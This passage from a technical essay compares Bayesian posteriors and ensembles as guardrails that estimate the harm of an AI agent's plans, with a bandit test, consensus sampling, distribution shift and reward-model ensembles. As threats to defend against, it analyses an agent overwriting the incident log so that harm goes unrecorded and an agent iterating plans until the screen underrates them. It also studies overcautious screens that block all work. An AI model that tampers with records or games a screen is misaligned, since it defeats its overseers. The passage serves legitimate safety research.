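Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit game in which a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. An agent chooses among ten arms, each of which has some of ten possible features. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise with a variance of 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a limit E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so an agent seeking high rewards is drawn towards the arms most likely to cause an explosion. Otherwise the episode lasts 25 turns.

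A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of exploding is above a threshold C, and if it forbids all ten, the episode stops. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes to compare guardrails based on Propositions 3.3 and 4.5 with one that averages over the posterior and one that, unlike the others, is given the true list.

With α close to 0, the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few arms and the agent often died. At middling values it performed much like the plain posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the other way round. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3, whose assumptions this game violates, was about as cautious as the one with a low α. Even the cheating guardrail had many deaths at C = 0.1, because the bound applies to each turn separately, and 25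 turns with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of exploding.

By our calculation, the cautious guardrail was so unproductive because it often rejected every arm, ending the game before the agent had learned anything. The theorem guarantees nothing here unless α is below 1/1,024, and any such α puts all 1,024 lists in the set before the first turn. The researchers set the limit E at the average reward of the best arm, which comes to about 4.1. Under the list that rewards all ten features, an arm with three features has a 13% chance of exploding and an arm with five has an 81% chance. At C = 0.1 the guardrail therefore allows only arms with two features or fewer, and about 57% of episodes have no such arm. Averaging over the posterior allows arms with up to four features, and at least one of the ten arms qualifies in about 99% of episodes.

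The company will face the same problem, because blocked plans produce no records, and without records the screen never becomes less cautious. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

In a second test, the agent pulled arms at random with no blocking and no explosions, and the researchers counted how often the highest estimate in the set was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall rate came from the safer arms, so the company would have to test separately how well its own screen works on dangerous plans.

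The game is a favorable test of the theorem because the posterior is exact and the true hypothesis is always among the candidates. It included no ensemble, so it can't show whether one would have done worse.

### Harm that happened and harm on record

Data about harm come from some recording process, such as the company's incident log. Two hypotheses can make the same predictions about everything else but interpret "harm" differently, the first as harm that occurred and the second as harm listed in the log. While the log works properly, both give the same probability to every record, so the ratio of their weights never changes and more records cannot favor the first hypothesis.

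Suppose the agent proposes a risky deletion followed by a step that overwrites the log. The first hypothesis gives this plan a 90% chance of harm and the second gives it 1%. If the prior favoured the second by 99 to 1, the weighted average is about 2% and the plan passes the company's screen. Under Proposition 4.5, with α small enough, both hypotheses stay in the set as long as the log has never failed, so the first hypothesis's 90% estimate blocks the plan.

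The protection has to work the first time. If the agent overwrites the log, the next record will read "no harm". The first hypothesis gave that record a probability of only 10%, while the second gave it 99%, so the first hypothesis's weight relative to the second drops about tenfold. A few more false entries could remove it from the set. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that the hypothesis about real harm should count tampering with the record as harmful in itself, so that the screen can block the first attempt.

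An ordinary ensemble has no comparable safeguard. All its members can learn to predict what the log records instead of the harm itself. They would then fit the log perfectly, and training would not reveal the error.

### Errors in the posterior

All of this applies to the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a large model. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio again counts on more computing power to close the gap, but his argument concerns the limit of unlimited computing power. The 2024 paper's last open problem is how to correct for the errors of a learned estimator, which the agent might learn to exploit.

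The size of the problem depends on the kind of error. If the estimator gets every weight right to within a factor of ten, the company can restore the guarantee by making α ten times smaller. Errors that are small only relative to the whole posterior are far worse. With 1,024 hypotheses, an approximation that misplaces 0.01% of the posterior could give the true hypothesis a weight of zero, because 0.01% is about twice the threshold. For the amortised networks and samplers we compared earlier, the reported errors are averages across predictions, which tell us very little about such small weights. According to the paper, approximating the set of plausible hypotheses is much more difficult than approximating the posterior.

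### Asking a person instead of blocking

The result about the true hypothesis keeping its weight is older than the harm bound. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda used it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) for a machine that imitates a human demonstrator. The imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and selects the plausible ones by the same rule with α. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the selected models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

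For example, suppose one plausible model of the company's administrator assigns 70% to restarting a server, 20% to waiting and 10% to deleting files, and another assigns 60%, 10% and 30%. The lowest values are 60%, 10% and 10%. The imitator takes each action with its lowest probability and asks the administrator the remaining 20% of the time, so it deletes files no more often than either model predicts.

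Cohen and colleagues assume only that the true demonstrator is in a countable class of models and has some prior weight. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is bounded. They also prove that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero, which matters because an imitator that always asked would be safe but useless. Unlike earlier theorems on imitation, the proof does not require the world to restart after a mistake.

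In their toy example, the imitator takes over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client who can tell that the recommendations don't follow the right pattern leaves for good. The imitator started with 3¹² = 531,441 models of the agent and α = 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. A client needs a recommendation in three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of recommendations.

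The imitator could still act with an α this small, whereas a small α stopped the bandit before its first move. This is because the imitator asks a question when its models disagree, and the answer is new evidence that helps to eliminate the wrong models. The company could do the same by sending blocked plans to an administrator, but this only works for plans whose consequences an administrator can judge.

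### What one can prove without a posterior

The harm bound doesn't require computing posterior weights. Suppose K hypotheses have equal prior weights. The same supermartingale shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the likelihood of the true hypothesis never falls below δ/K times the highest likelihood on the list. An engineer can therefore keep every hypothesis that meets this threshold and act on the worst of their predictions. With 1,024 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the threshold is again 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. Löhr and colleagues' rule of keeping models by relative likelihood has the same form, though they used much higher thresholds.

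So an equivalent theorem exists for an ensemble that contains every hypothesis, which partly counters Skalse's claim. The theorem does not cover the usual ensemble of five or ten trained networks, which contains only a tiny fraction of the hypotheses and probably omits the true one.

Other theorems apply to that kind of ensemble. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, limit the error on new cases of any weighted mixture of predictors. Let the loss be the squared difference between the estimated probability of harm and the outcome, counted as 1 for harm and 0 for none. In a standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ over n independent records, every set of weights Q satisfies

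L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

where L is the average loss of the members on new plans, L̂ is their average loss on the records, and P is a prior that the engineer fixed before seeing the data. The averaged prediction can only do better than the members' average. Q need not be the posterior. It can be an equal mixture of five members that some training method picked out.

With 10,000 records, δ = 0.05 and an equal prior on 1,024 hypotheses, the PAC-Bayes margin is 0.026 for five distinct members and 0.028 for a single one. For a single theory with a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it is only 0.062. The harm bound needed an α of 10⁻³² for such a theory because α must shrink in proportion to the prior weight, while the PAC-Bayes margin depends on the logarithm of that weight. PAC-Bayes also doesn't assume that any of the hypotheses is true.

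The price is that it covers only the average over plans like those on record. An ensemble could have a tiny average loss and be wrong about every night-time deletion, since the records contain none. It also fails if the agent chooses its plans to suit the screen, because the new plans then no longer come from the old distribution. And a margin of 0.026 is no help with a limit of 0.05%. (For real networks there is a technical difficulty as well. A finite set of exact weight settings has an infinite KL divergence from a bell-curve prior, so the engineer has to add noise to the weights or round them off.)

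Regret bounds do cover an agent that chooses its own actions. Regret is the total reward an agent loses by not always taking the best action. In ensemble sampling, the agent picks one member at random each round, acts as if that member were right, and updates all the members with noisy copies of the result, much like the method of Osband and colleagues. In *Ensemble Sampling for Linear Bandits*, Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023) proved that when rewards are a linear function of d features, an ensemble of order d log T members has a regret of order (d log T)^(5/2) · √T over T rounds. With ten features, d log T is about 92 for 10,000 rounds and about 138 for a million. Earlier analyses had needed ensembles that grew in proportion to T.

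This is good news for small ensembles because the number of members grows so slowly, but it is a weak safety guarantee. If the unstated constant in the bound were 1, then with ten features the bound would exceed the regret from losing everything in every round until T reached nearly two trillion. Ensembles surely do better in practice, but the proof doesn't show it. A disaster also counts in the regret as one bad round among many, which the agent is meant to learn from. The theorem also assumes that the reward is linear in the known features, so here too the truth has to be in the class.

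### One good member

Consensus sampling makes a different assumption, namely that enough members of a group are safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, which Kalai and colleagues published in 2025, deals with k models that each write outputs with known probabilities. In each round, the algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) picks a model at random and lets it propose an output y. It accepts y with probability

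(average of the s smallest of the k probabilities of y) / (average of all k)

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

The chance of proposing y in a given round is the average of the k models' probabilities for y. Multiplying this by the chance of accepting y gives the chance of doing both, which is the average of the s smallest probabilities. That can't exceed the average over any s of the models, including the s safest. Over R rounds, the chance of a harmful output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

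Suppose three of the company's five agents write a certain destructive plan with probability 0.0001 and the other two write it half the time. With s = 3, one of the two bad agents will often propose the plan, but the algorithm accepts it only about once in 2,000 proposals. Over ten rounds, the total risk is at most 0.1%. However, if the safe agents word their plans so differently that no plan is likely under three of them, the algorithm rejects nearly everything and usually abstains. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes the original control over risk as only partial. Its method tracks acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and excludes models that seem unsafe for the task.

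With s = 1 and R = 1, the probability that the algorithm outputs y is the lowest probability that any model gives y, and the algorithm abstains with the remaining probability. This is the rule of Cohen and colleagues, except that the algorithm abstains instead of asking the demonstrator. The two guarantees differ only in how the models are chosen. In consensus sampling, someone chooses the models and assumes that enough of them are safe. In the imitation theorem, the posterior determines which models are used, and the proof shows that the true model will be among them if the prior included it.

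The same comparison applies to a harm screen. If at least one member of an ensemble never underestimates harm, the ensemble's highest estimate is always a valid bound, and no theorem is needed to show it. This condition is in one way much weaker than requiring a prior to include the truth, because that member can be wrong about server loads and everything else that doesn't affect harm. But the company can't know whether training has produced such a member. If one training run in 500 produces one, an ensemble of ten will lack one 98% of the time. By contrast, if a prior's hypotheses are readable, an engineer can at least try to check before training whether it includes a particular danger.

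### Are dangerous predictors rare?

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper behind LawZero's design, Bengio and colleagues turn to the network that approximates the posterior. They worry about a network that passes through a dangerous state during training, before it gets close to the posterior. They call a network dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Their main theorem is that at every step of training

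P(the network is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks, at any level of training loss, among randomly initialised networks with about that loss. C is the largest factor by which training raises the share at any level of loss. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

The proof averages over levels of loss, so the bound depends entirely on the two numbers. The paper argues that both are small but does not measure them. It acknowledges that neither can be computed directly in practice, and that a search for dangerous networks could disprove the claim that R is small but could not prove it.

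The argument about R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm occurs only if the guardrail misjudges 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of networks make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is only an illustration, and the paper's theorem doesn't assume independence.

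The figure would be very different if the mistakes had a shared cause. If 1% of networks have failed to learn what a vulnerable user sounds like, about 1% will make all 10,000 mistakes. The maintenance screen could fail in the same way, since a network that has learned the hours rule misjudges every night-time deletion for the same reason.

An appendix makes the idea of rarity more precise by treating a network's deviations from the posterior as a vector in d dimensions, m of which matter for the harm. If the vector points in a random direction, an average share m/d of its squared length lies in those m dimensions. With d = 1,000 and m = 10, that average is 1%, and the probability that the share reaches 10% is below about 4 × 10⁻³². But if networks tend to err in those dimensions, so that 10% is a typical share, roughly half of them will reach that level and be dangerous. The paper acknowledges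 that its estimate can fail in this way.

The argument for C is that training never rewards a network for the effects of its answers. The training data are fixed, the loss measures only disagreement with the posterior, and nobody may select a version by its effects after deployment. Any increase in the dangerous share would then have to come from an accidental correlation. These conditions rule out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. The design also doesn't start from a pre-trained language model, so the company couldn't apply the argument to the models it can already buy.

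The closest thing to a measurement is an experiment by Mingard and colleagues, in which training found the common functions about as often as posterior sampling did. That is encouraging for C, but the experiment could not cover rare functions, and the dangerous ones are supposed to be rare.

LawZero publicly presents the result as a mathematical argument that, under clearly stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small. The paper excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which would include a wrong answer about the night-time deletion. It measures danger by the exact posterior's predictions rather than by what actually happens. It also assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough over a whole deployment, and that the model class contains a correct model of the world.

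The proof doesn't require a loss that trains the network towards a posterior, so the same inequality holds for a network trained in the ordinary way, with its own C and R. The bound may even be an argument for using an ensemble. If C × R is 1% and the company trains five networks independently, the chance that all five are dangerous is at most one in ten billion. A screen in which any network can veto a plan would then almost always include a safe network. The argument that C is small does depend on how the network is trained, but an ensemble can follow the same rules.

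### When no hypothesis is true

The harm bound no longer holds if the true hypothesis has a prior weight of zero. Bengio and colleagues give a coin-toss example that also applies to the screen. Suppose a certain kind of plan does harm exactly half the time, and the screen has only two hypotheses, which put the chance at 60% and 40%. Each harmful outcome multiplies the odds between them by 1.5, and each harmless one divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 plans, the numbers of harmful and harmless outcomes will typically differ by about 100, and the odds will be around 4 × 10¹⁷ to one in favour of one wrong hypothesis. Later the difference will reverse, and the odds will favour the other wrong hypothesis just as strongly.

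Whenever the 40% hypothesis is ahead by that much, it is the only one in the plausible set, so the "bound" of 40% is below the true 50%. An ensemble that gave the two hypotheses equal weight would predict exactly 50%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues were referring to this kind of case when they said that combining models can beat Bayesian averaging if none of the models is true.

The posterior tends to favour the hypotheses closest to the truth, but closeness depends on all the data and not only on harm. The usual reply, that the posterior will favour a hypothesis close enough to the truth if the class contains one, therefore doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of harm. Suppose one hypothesis about the company's network predicts routine traffic slightly better than a rival, by 0.01 in log probability per record, but is wrong about backups. Over 10,000 records, its odds against the rival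 increase by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. An incident that favours the rival by nine to one reduces those odds only by a factor of nine, so it would take 46 such incidents to cancel the increase.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that this problem can arise in ordinary regression. Their model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but some data points had noise and others had none. The model included the correct trend, but as the data grew, the posterior moved its weight to more complicated curves that predicted worse.

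Their remedy is to make the data count for less:

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h)^η · P(h)

with an exponent η below 1, which they choose by how well the resulting predictions do on the data. In the example with two wrong hypotheses, η = 0.01 reduces the odds from 4 × 10¹⁷ to about 1.5 to one, and the average estimate is then within two percentage points of the truth. The change does no damage to the harm bound where that bound applies. When the true hypothesis is on the list, its inverse weight is still a supermartingale for any η between 0 and 1. But with η = 0.01 the screen needs a hundred times as many records to discard a false hypothesis, and until then that hypothesis can go on blocking plans.

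Bengio and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by using a language rich enough to express any scientific theory, including computer code of any length. The class then contains the truth, but a prior that halves with every extra bit may give it almost no weight. If the shortest correct account of the company's network took 10,000 bits, only about 200 words of plain text, α would have to be below 10⁻³⁰¹¹. A bound that depended on only part of a theory, such as the part about backups, might not need such a small α. The 2024 paper lists finding such a bound as another open problem.

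## Testing on inputs unlike the training data

No existing proof applies to a screen that anyone could build yet, so the company has to test the finished screen on plans unlike those in its records. Skalse's first argument for Bayesian methods was that they should handle inputs unlike their training data better, or at least signal when they are about to fail.

Suppose a photographer took every training picture of a tank by day and every picture of an empty field at night. A network can fit all the pictures by recognising tanks or by recognising daylight. Suppose 90% of the posterior probability lies on networks that use daylight. For a picture of a tank at night, these networks give a 1% probability of a tank, and the others give 99%. The posterior predictive probability of a tank is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99, or about 11%.

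Skalse objects that ordinary training would probably return a single daylight network, with its confident estimate of 1%. Greenblatt replies that nine out of ten posterior samples rely on the same false cue. Both points fit this example. The posterior's estimate of 11% is some warning, but it is still a bad estimate for a picture with a tank in it. If training finds the two kinds of network in the same proportions as the posterior, an ensemble of five has a 59% chance of containing only daylight networks, and the engineer needs 29 networks for a 95% chance of including one that recognises tanks.

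On some unfamiliar inputs, an accurate posterior does much worse than one ordinary network.

### How averaging can add noise

Suppose a model predicts the hours of downtime from a plan as

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where x₁ is the size of the restart and x₂ is a field in the server logs that has always been zero. Each weight has the prior N(0, 1). The records fix w₁ at about 1. But w₂ has only ever multiplied a zero, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets w₂ to zero, because nothing in the data pulls it anywhere else.

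Then a software update starts to fill the field with meaningless numbers.

| Value of x₂ | Trained network, x₁ = 1 | Posterior average, x₁ = 1 | Posterior average, x₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 hours | 1.0 hours | 0 hours |
| 3 | 1.0 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 30 | 1.0 hours | 12.5 hours | 12.0 hours |

In the last row, the posterior average hardly depends on the plan any more. Without the cut-off at zero, the positive and negative values of w₂ would cancel and the average would stay at 1, which is why models that are linear in their weights largely avoid the problem.

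*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout training. In the company's logs, for example, used and free disk space always add up to the size of the disk. With independent Gaussian priors, the matching combination of first-layer weights has exactly the same spread in the posterior as in the prior, while the single best setting of the weights (which ordinary training approximates) makes that combination zero. If a faulty log breaks the sum, each posterior sample therefore multiplies the discrepancy by a random number.

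In the long HMC runs described earlier, the HMC average was more than five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on clean photographs. On coarsely pixelated photographs, it got 44% right and the ordinary network 69%. New experiments on handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are always black, were designed to explain this reversal. The HMC samples had noisy first-layer weights at those pixels, while the ordinary network had weights near zero there. On foggy or brightened digits, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten stayed above 90% accuracy.

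The ensemble is robust because the penalty shrinks each member's unused weights. Without the penalty, those weights stay at their random starting values. This happened in the earlier example with two weights, where the leftover spread made an ensemble match the posterior.

The inaccuracy of variational inference with independent weights partly protects it, because the method usually understates the spread of such combinations, as in the earlier example of a sum and a difference. On digits with added noise, a fully connected network trained this way was 62.5% accurate, compared with 43.2% for HMC and 70.6% for ordinary training. The inaccuracy gives no protection when a single input is always zero, as in the table above.

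Very small datasets cause the same problem, because a few examples leave many directions unexplored. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53.4% accurate and ordinary training was 66.4% accurate. With 1,000, both were about 90% accurate.

### Is the added spread always a fault?

All these tests use shifts that don't change the right answer. A pixelated photo of a frog should still be labelled a frog, so a method that ignores the pixelation is bound to score well. The company also has to worry about shifts that affect the answer. Suppose x₂ is a warning that someone is rebuilding the backups, and this warning was never on in the old records. Every member of a well-regularised ensemble will have learned to ignore it, so all of them will confidently predict one hour of downtime. Among the posterior samples, by contrast, 37% predict no downtime and 16% predict more than four hours when x₂ = 3. That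 disagreement could prompt the company to ask an administrator.

Izmailov and colleagues anticipate part of this defence. They argue that a good estimate of uncertainty should not collapse when an image is still easy to recognise, and they found that the Bayesian networks had much worse log scores than the ensembles on heavily corrupted images. Their argument seems right for images. Whether it holds for a harm screen depends on how often a new signal is noise and how often it is a danger, which no image benchmark measures.

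### Changing the prior

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is a prior on the first-layer weights that follows the variation in the training inputs:

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. In the downtime example, the variance of x₂ in training is zero, so w₂ has a prior variance of only ε. With ε = 0.0001, a reading of 3 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 hours instead of 3.

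This prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on many corruptions, though they still did worse than a single ordinary network on photographs with altered contrast. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) later showed that transforming the inputs can produce the same effect without changing the prior. In the example, multiplying x₂ by 0.01 before it enters the network has the same effect as the smaller prior variance. With either method, the screen also stops responding to the backup warning, so the company should choose which unused inputs to suppress instead of relying on the covariance for all of them.

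### A direct test of the tank problem

A small experiment in the same paper is close to what Skalse and Greenblatt disagree about. Izmailov and colleagues trained on images of digits with ten added pixels that perfectly identified the correct digit, then tested on images without that cue.

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 88.7% | 48.6% |
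| Ensemble of ten | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| HMC, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| HMC, covariance prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

Ensembling did not improve accuracy on the fully connected network, as Skalse would expect, while HMC raised it by two points but had a slightly worse log score. On the convolutional network, which relied on the cue far more, ensembling raised accuracy by 24 points and HMC by 16. So Skalse was too pessimistic about ensembles in the case where the cue did most damage, and Greenblatt was right that sampling the posterior doesn't remove that damage. The two methods still behaved differently, with a nine-point difference on the convolutional network.

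The covariance prior didn't help here because it gives larger weights to inputs that vary strongly in training, as the planted pixels do. It suppresses inputs that never changed, but a false cue changes with the answer. Only a prior that makes the cue itself less plausible can correct for this.

The experiment used a single HMC chain with 90 retained samples, and the researchers call for a deeper study. Still, the 2024 exchange lacked a test of this kind.

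### Natural shifts

Artificial noise may be a poor guide to the inputs the company will meet. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) used WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the test data differ from the training data for ordinary reasons, such as a new location or a later year. Except on one regression task, they took networks already trained on a similar task and trained them further, as the company would probably do to build its screen.

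The table shows four of the six tasks. SWAG fits a bell curve to weights recorded late in training, and the variational method applies Bayesian inference only to the last layer. The score for animals is an F1 score that weights rare and common species equally and has a maximum of 1. The other scores are accuracies.

| Task and shift | One network | Ensemble | Variational | Ensemble of SWAG models |
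|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new camera sites | 0.280 | 0.312 | 0.282 | 0.337 |
| Land use, other years, worst region | 31.0% | 34.2% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| Treated cells, new laboratory batches | 8.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 42.0% | 41.9% | 53.7% | 42.9% |

On the three image tasks, ensembles clearly beat single networks, and giving each member its own bell curve added little. On the comments, the ensemble was no better than one network. The same was true of a second text task, predicting star ratings for reviewers who were not in the training set. For the reviewer at the tenth percentile, both the single network and the ensemble scored 45.3%.

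Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text models failed to diversify because all the members started from the same pre-trained weights and ended in the same region. But the image networks also started from shared weights, except for a new final layer, so that can't be the whole explanation. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, a small language model, and the failure may be specific to it.

The variational gain on comments offers some support for Greenblatt's idea that a Bayesian treatment of a small head captures most of the benefit. Weaker regularisation explains part of the gain. Reducing the weight penalty in ordinary training also raised accuracy, although the variational method stayed ahead.

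The comments also show how an average can hide a failure. Over all comments, the ensemble was 91.6% accurate, and its confidence was within about one percentage point of its accuracy. The researchers also grouped the comments by which demographic groups they mention. On the worst group, the ensemble was 41.9% accurate and about 77% confident on average, while the more accurate variational model was 54% accurate and about 90% confident. If the company checked only the overall calibration of a screen like either of these, it would find almost nothing wrong.

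In a separate test on heavily corrupted photographs, Seligmann and colleagues compared each method's predictions with the old HMC samples. HMC was 59.2% accurate, the method closest to it was 65.7% accurate, and the deep ensemble, which was further away, was 73.3% accurate. The ensemble was already four points ahead of HMC on clean images, so the corruption accounts for only ten points of the fourteen-point gap. Even so, closeness to this posterior was a poor predictor of accuracy under corruption.

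### Newer comparisons

More recent work has not shown either approach to be better in general. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks across several datasets and architectures. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones consistently did better on familiar data. The Bayesian ones did better on unfamiliar data, but gave up some performance on familiar data to do so. This supports Skalse's position, although the study compared two kinds of ensemble. The company might accept the trade-off for a screen, where a rare bad miss matters more than many slightly worse routine estimates.

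Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, tested a smaller problem in which they could compute the correct answer for any input. They trained networks with only 963 weights each on 80,000 points from a formula used in simulations of turbulent flow, then tested them outside the range of those points. An ensemble of 40 networks had the best log score in both outside regions they tried, ahead of dropout, variational inference and a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process, whose posterior they could calculate exactly, was more accurate on average, but its uncertainty estimates were evidently worse. This can happen when the prior is a poor match for the function outside the data.

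An ensemble can outperform other methods and still be unreliable on shifted data. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), deep ensembles again beat dropout and a less resource-intensive method in which members share most of their weights. But under the most severe corruption, the deep ensemble's accuracy on small photographs fell from 95% to 58%, and its calibration error rose from under 1 percentage point to about 21. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), which compares nine methods for scoring sleep recordings, still describes as unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging systematically improves reliability under shift.

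### Reward models and shared errors

Reward models are the closest tested analogue of a harm estimator because, unlike these image and text classifiers, they are used in ways that tend to expose their errors. A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Developers use the scores to train the language model or choose among its answers, and either process tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Similarly, an agent that keeps rewriting a plan will find one whose harm the screen underrates.

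Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained an ensemble of reward models from one pre-trained language model. The members had different random final layers and saw different resamples of the data. The members' averaged predictions were well calibrated, but their disagreement was only weakly related to their errors. Using that disagreement to choose new comparisons for people to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pre-training had made the members too similar.

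Coste and colleagues (2023) were more encouraging in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained ensembles of five smaller ones on its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then scored each answer by the lowest of the five rewards, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

R(x) = average of Rᵢ(x) − λ · variance of Rᵢ(x)

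where Rᵢ is the reward from member i and λ sets the size of the penalty. When the language model wrote many answers and the ensemble picked the best, these cautious scores almost eliminated the usual decline from over-optimisation and improved the final result by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning they reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it.

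If four members mistakenly give an answer a reward of 3 and the fifth gives −2, using the lowest score reveals the error. If all five mistakenly give it 3, neither rule detects the error. Coste and colleagues' design may understate how often all the members make the same mistake when the judges are human, because the large model that stood in for them was also a neural network and its preferences were correct by definition.

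Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) studied mistakes shared by ensemble members in *Helping or Herding?*. They compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in the final stage of training with ensembles whose members also had separate pre-training runs. Both did better than single reward models, and separate pre-training helped more, but neither eliminated the problem. For example, a model trained to write helpful answers drifted towards formatting them as lists, and every member of the ensemble kept rewarding it.

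A little algebra shows why adding members can't fix this. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The average of M members then has error variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

With ρ = 0.8, five members reduce the variance by only 16%, and infinitely many would reduce it by 20%. The members' disagreement reflects only the unshared part of the variance, 0.2σ², so with many members it is about a quarter of the error variance that remains.

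A Bayesian reward model can have the same weakness. In 2024 Adam Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA, which fits a bell curve around one trained adapter, to a reward model. Penalising answers with uncertain rewards reduced over-optimisation when the system chose the best of many answers. But all the samples from such a posterior share one pre-trained model and lie around one solution, so there is little reason to expect them to disagree about a habit like the lists. Samples from a posterior that also covered the pre-trained weights might disagree, but nobody can draw them for a large language model.

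### Making the members disagree

An engineer can also train the members to disagree where the data allow it. DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), uses unlabelled examples of the new kind of input. It trains a network with several output heads, all of which must fit the labelled data. An extra term in the loss penalises the heads for giving related answers on the unlabelled inputs:

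loss = misfit on labelled data + λ · mutual information between heads on unlabelled data

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Another term stops a head from becoming independent by giving nearly every input the same label. Afterwards, a person picks the best head by using a few new labels or looking at what each head responds to.

In the tank example, suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of tanks by day, tanks at night, empty fields by day and empty fields at night. The mutual information between the two heads' answers is one bit if both recognise daylight, because each answer determines the other, and zero if one recognises daylight and the other recognises tanks. The penalty therefore favours keeping both rules, and one labelled picture of a tank at night is enough to choose between them. With random restarts, it took 29 networks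 to be fairly sure of including the tank rule, but here two heads can be enough.

This supports Greenblatt's view that the choice of hypotheses matters more than sampling the posterior faithfully. DivDis isn't designed to match posterior weights. It would keep the tank rule whether that rule had 10% of the posterior or 0.001%, provided that training could find it. But the same evidence also supports Skalse's demand that a system keep track of the plausible alternatives, since an ordinary ensemble often doesn't.

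The method learns nothing about tanks at night if every unlabelled picture of a tank was taken by day. Real inputs also contain many possible cues, so one head may rely on daylight and the other on the colour of the grass, with neither recognising a tank. The company can easily get unlabelled inputs by having the agent write unusual plans without carrying them out. The few labels are harder to get, because somebody has to work out what those plans would have done.

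### A test for the company's screen

The company can combine these designs into one test, which should compare an ensemble, an approximate posterior over the same networks, and an ensemble whose members are forced to disagree, using the same records and computing budget for all three.

1. **Plant false cues.** In a copy of the records, the engineer gives every harmful plan a ticket number ending in 7, then tests on plans where the ticket number means nothing. The engineer repeats this with several cues and with the cue correct in only 99% or 90% of the records.
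2. **Hold out real shifts.** The engineer keeps back a whole site, a later year and the plans of a newer agent, and nobody tunes the screen on them. Results for each group matter more than the average.
3. **Count confident errors.** Among the held-out plans that every member or sample rates as safe, the engineer counts how many do harm.
4. **Let the agent choose.** The agent writes 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 versions of a plan, and the screen picks the one it rates safest. In a simulator, the engineer checks whether the chosen plans become more harmful as the number of versions grows.

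Making the cue wrong in some training records helps separate a lack of evidence from a failure to use it. If the cue is always right, the records give no evidence to separate it from the true rule, so which one a model learns depends on the prior or on how training happens to go. If the cue is wrong in 100 of 10,000 records and each rule predicts with 90% confidence, those 100 records favour the true rule by a factor of 9¹⁰⁰. An exact posterior over just those two rules would drop the cue. A large network may keep it and memorise the exceptions, and a posterior over such networks may include many that do the same. If the approximate posterior beat the ensemble on any planted cue, it would probably be on one that is sometimes wrong.

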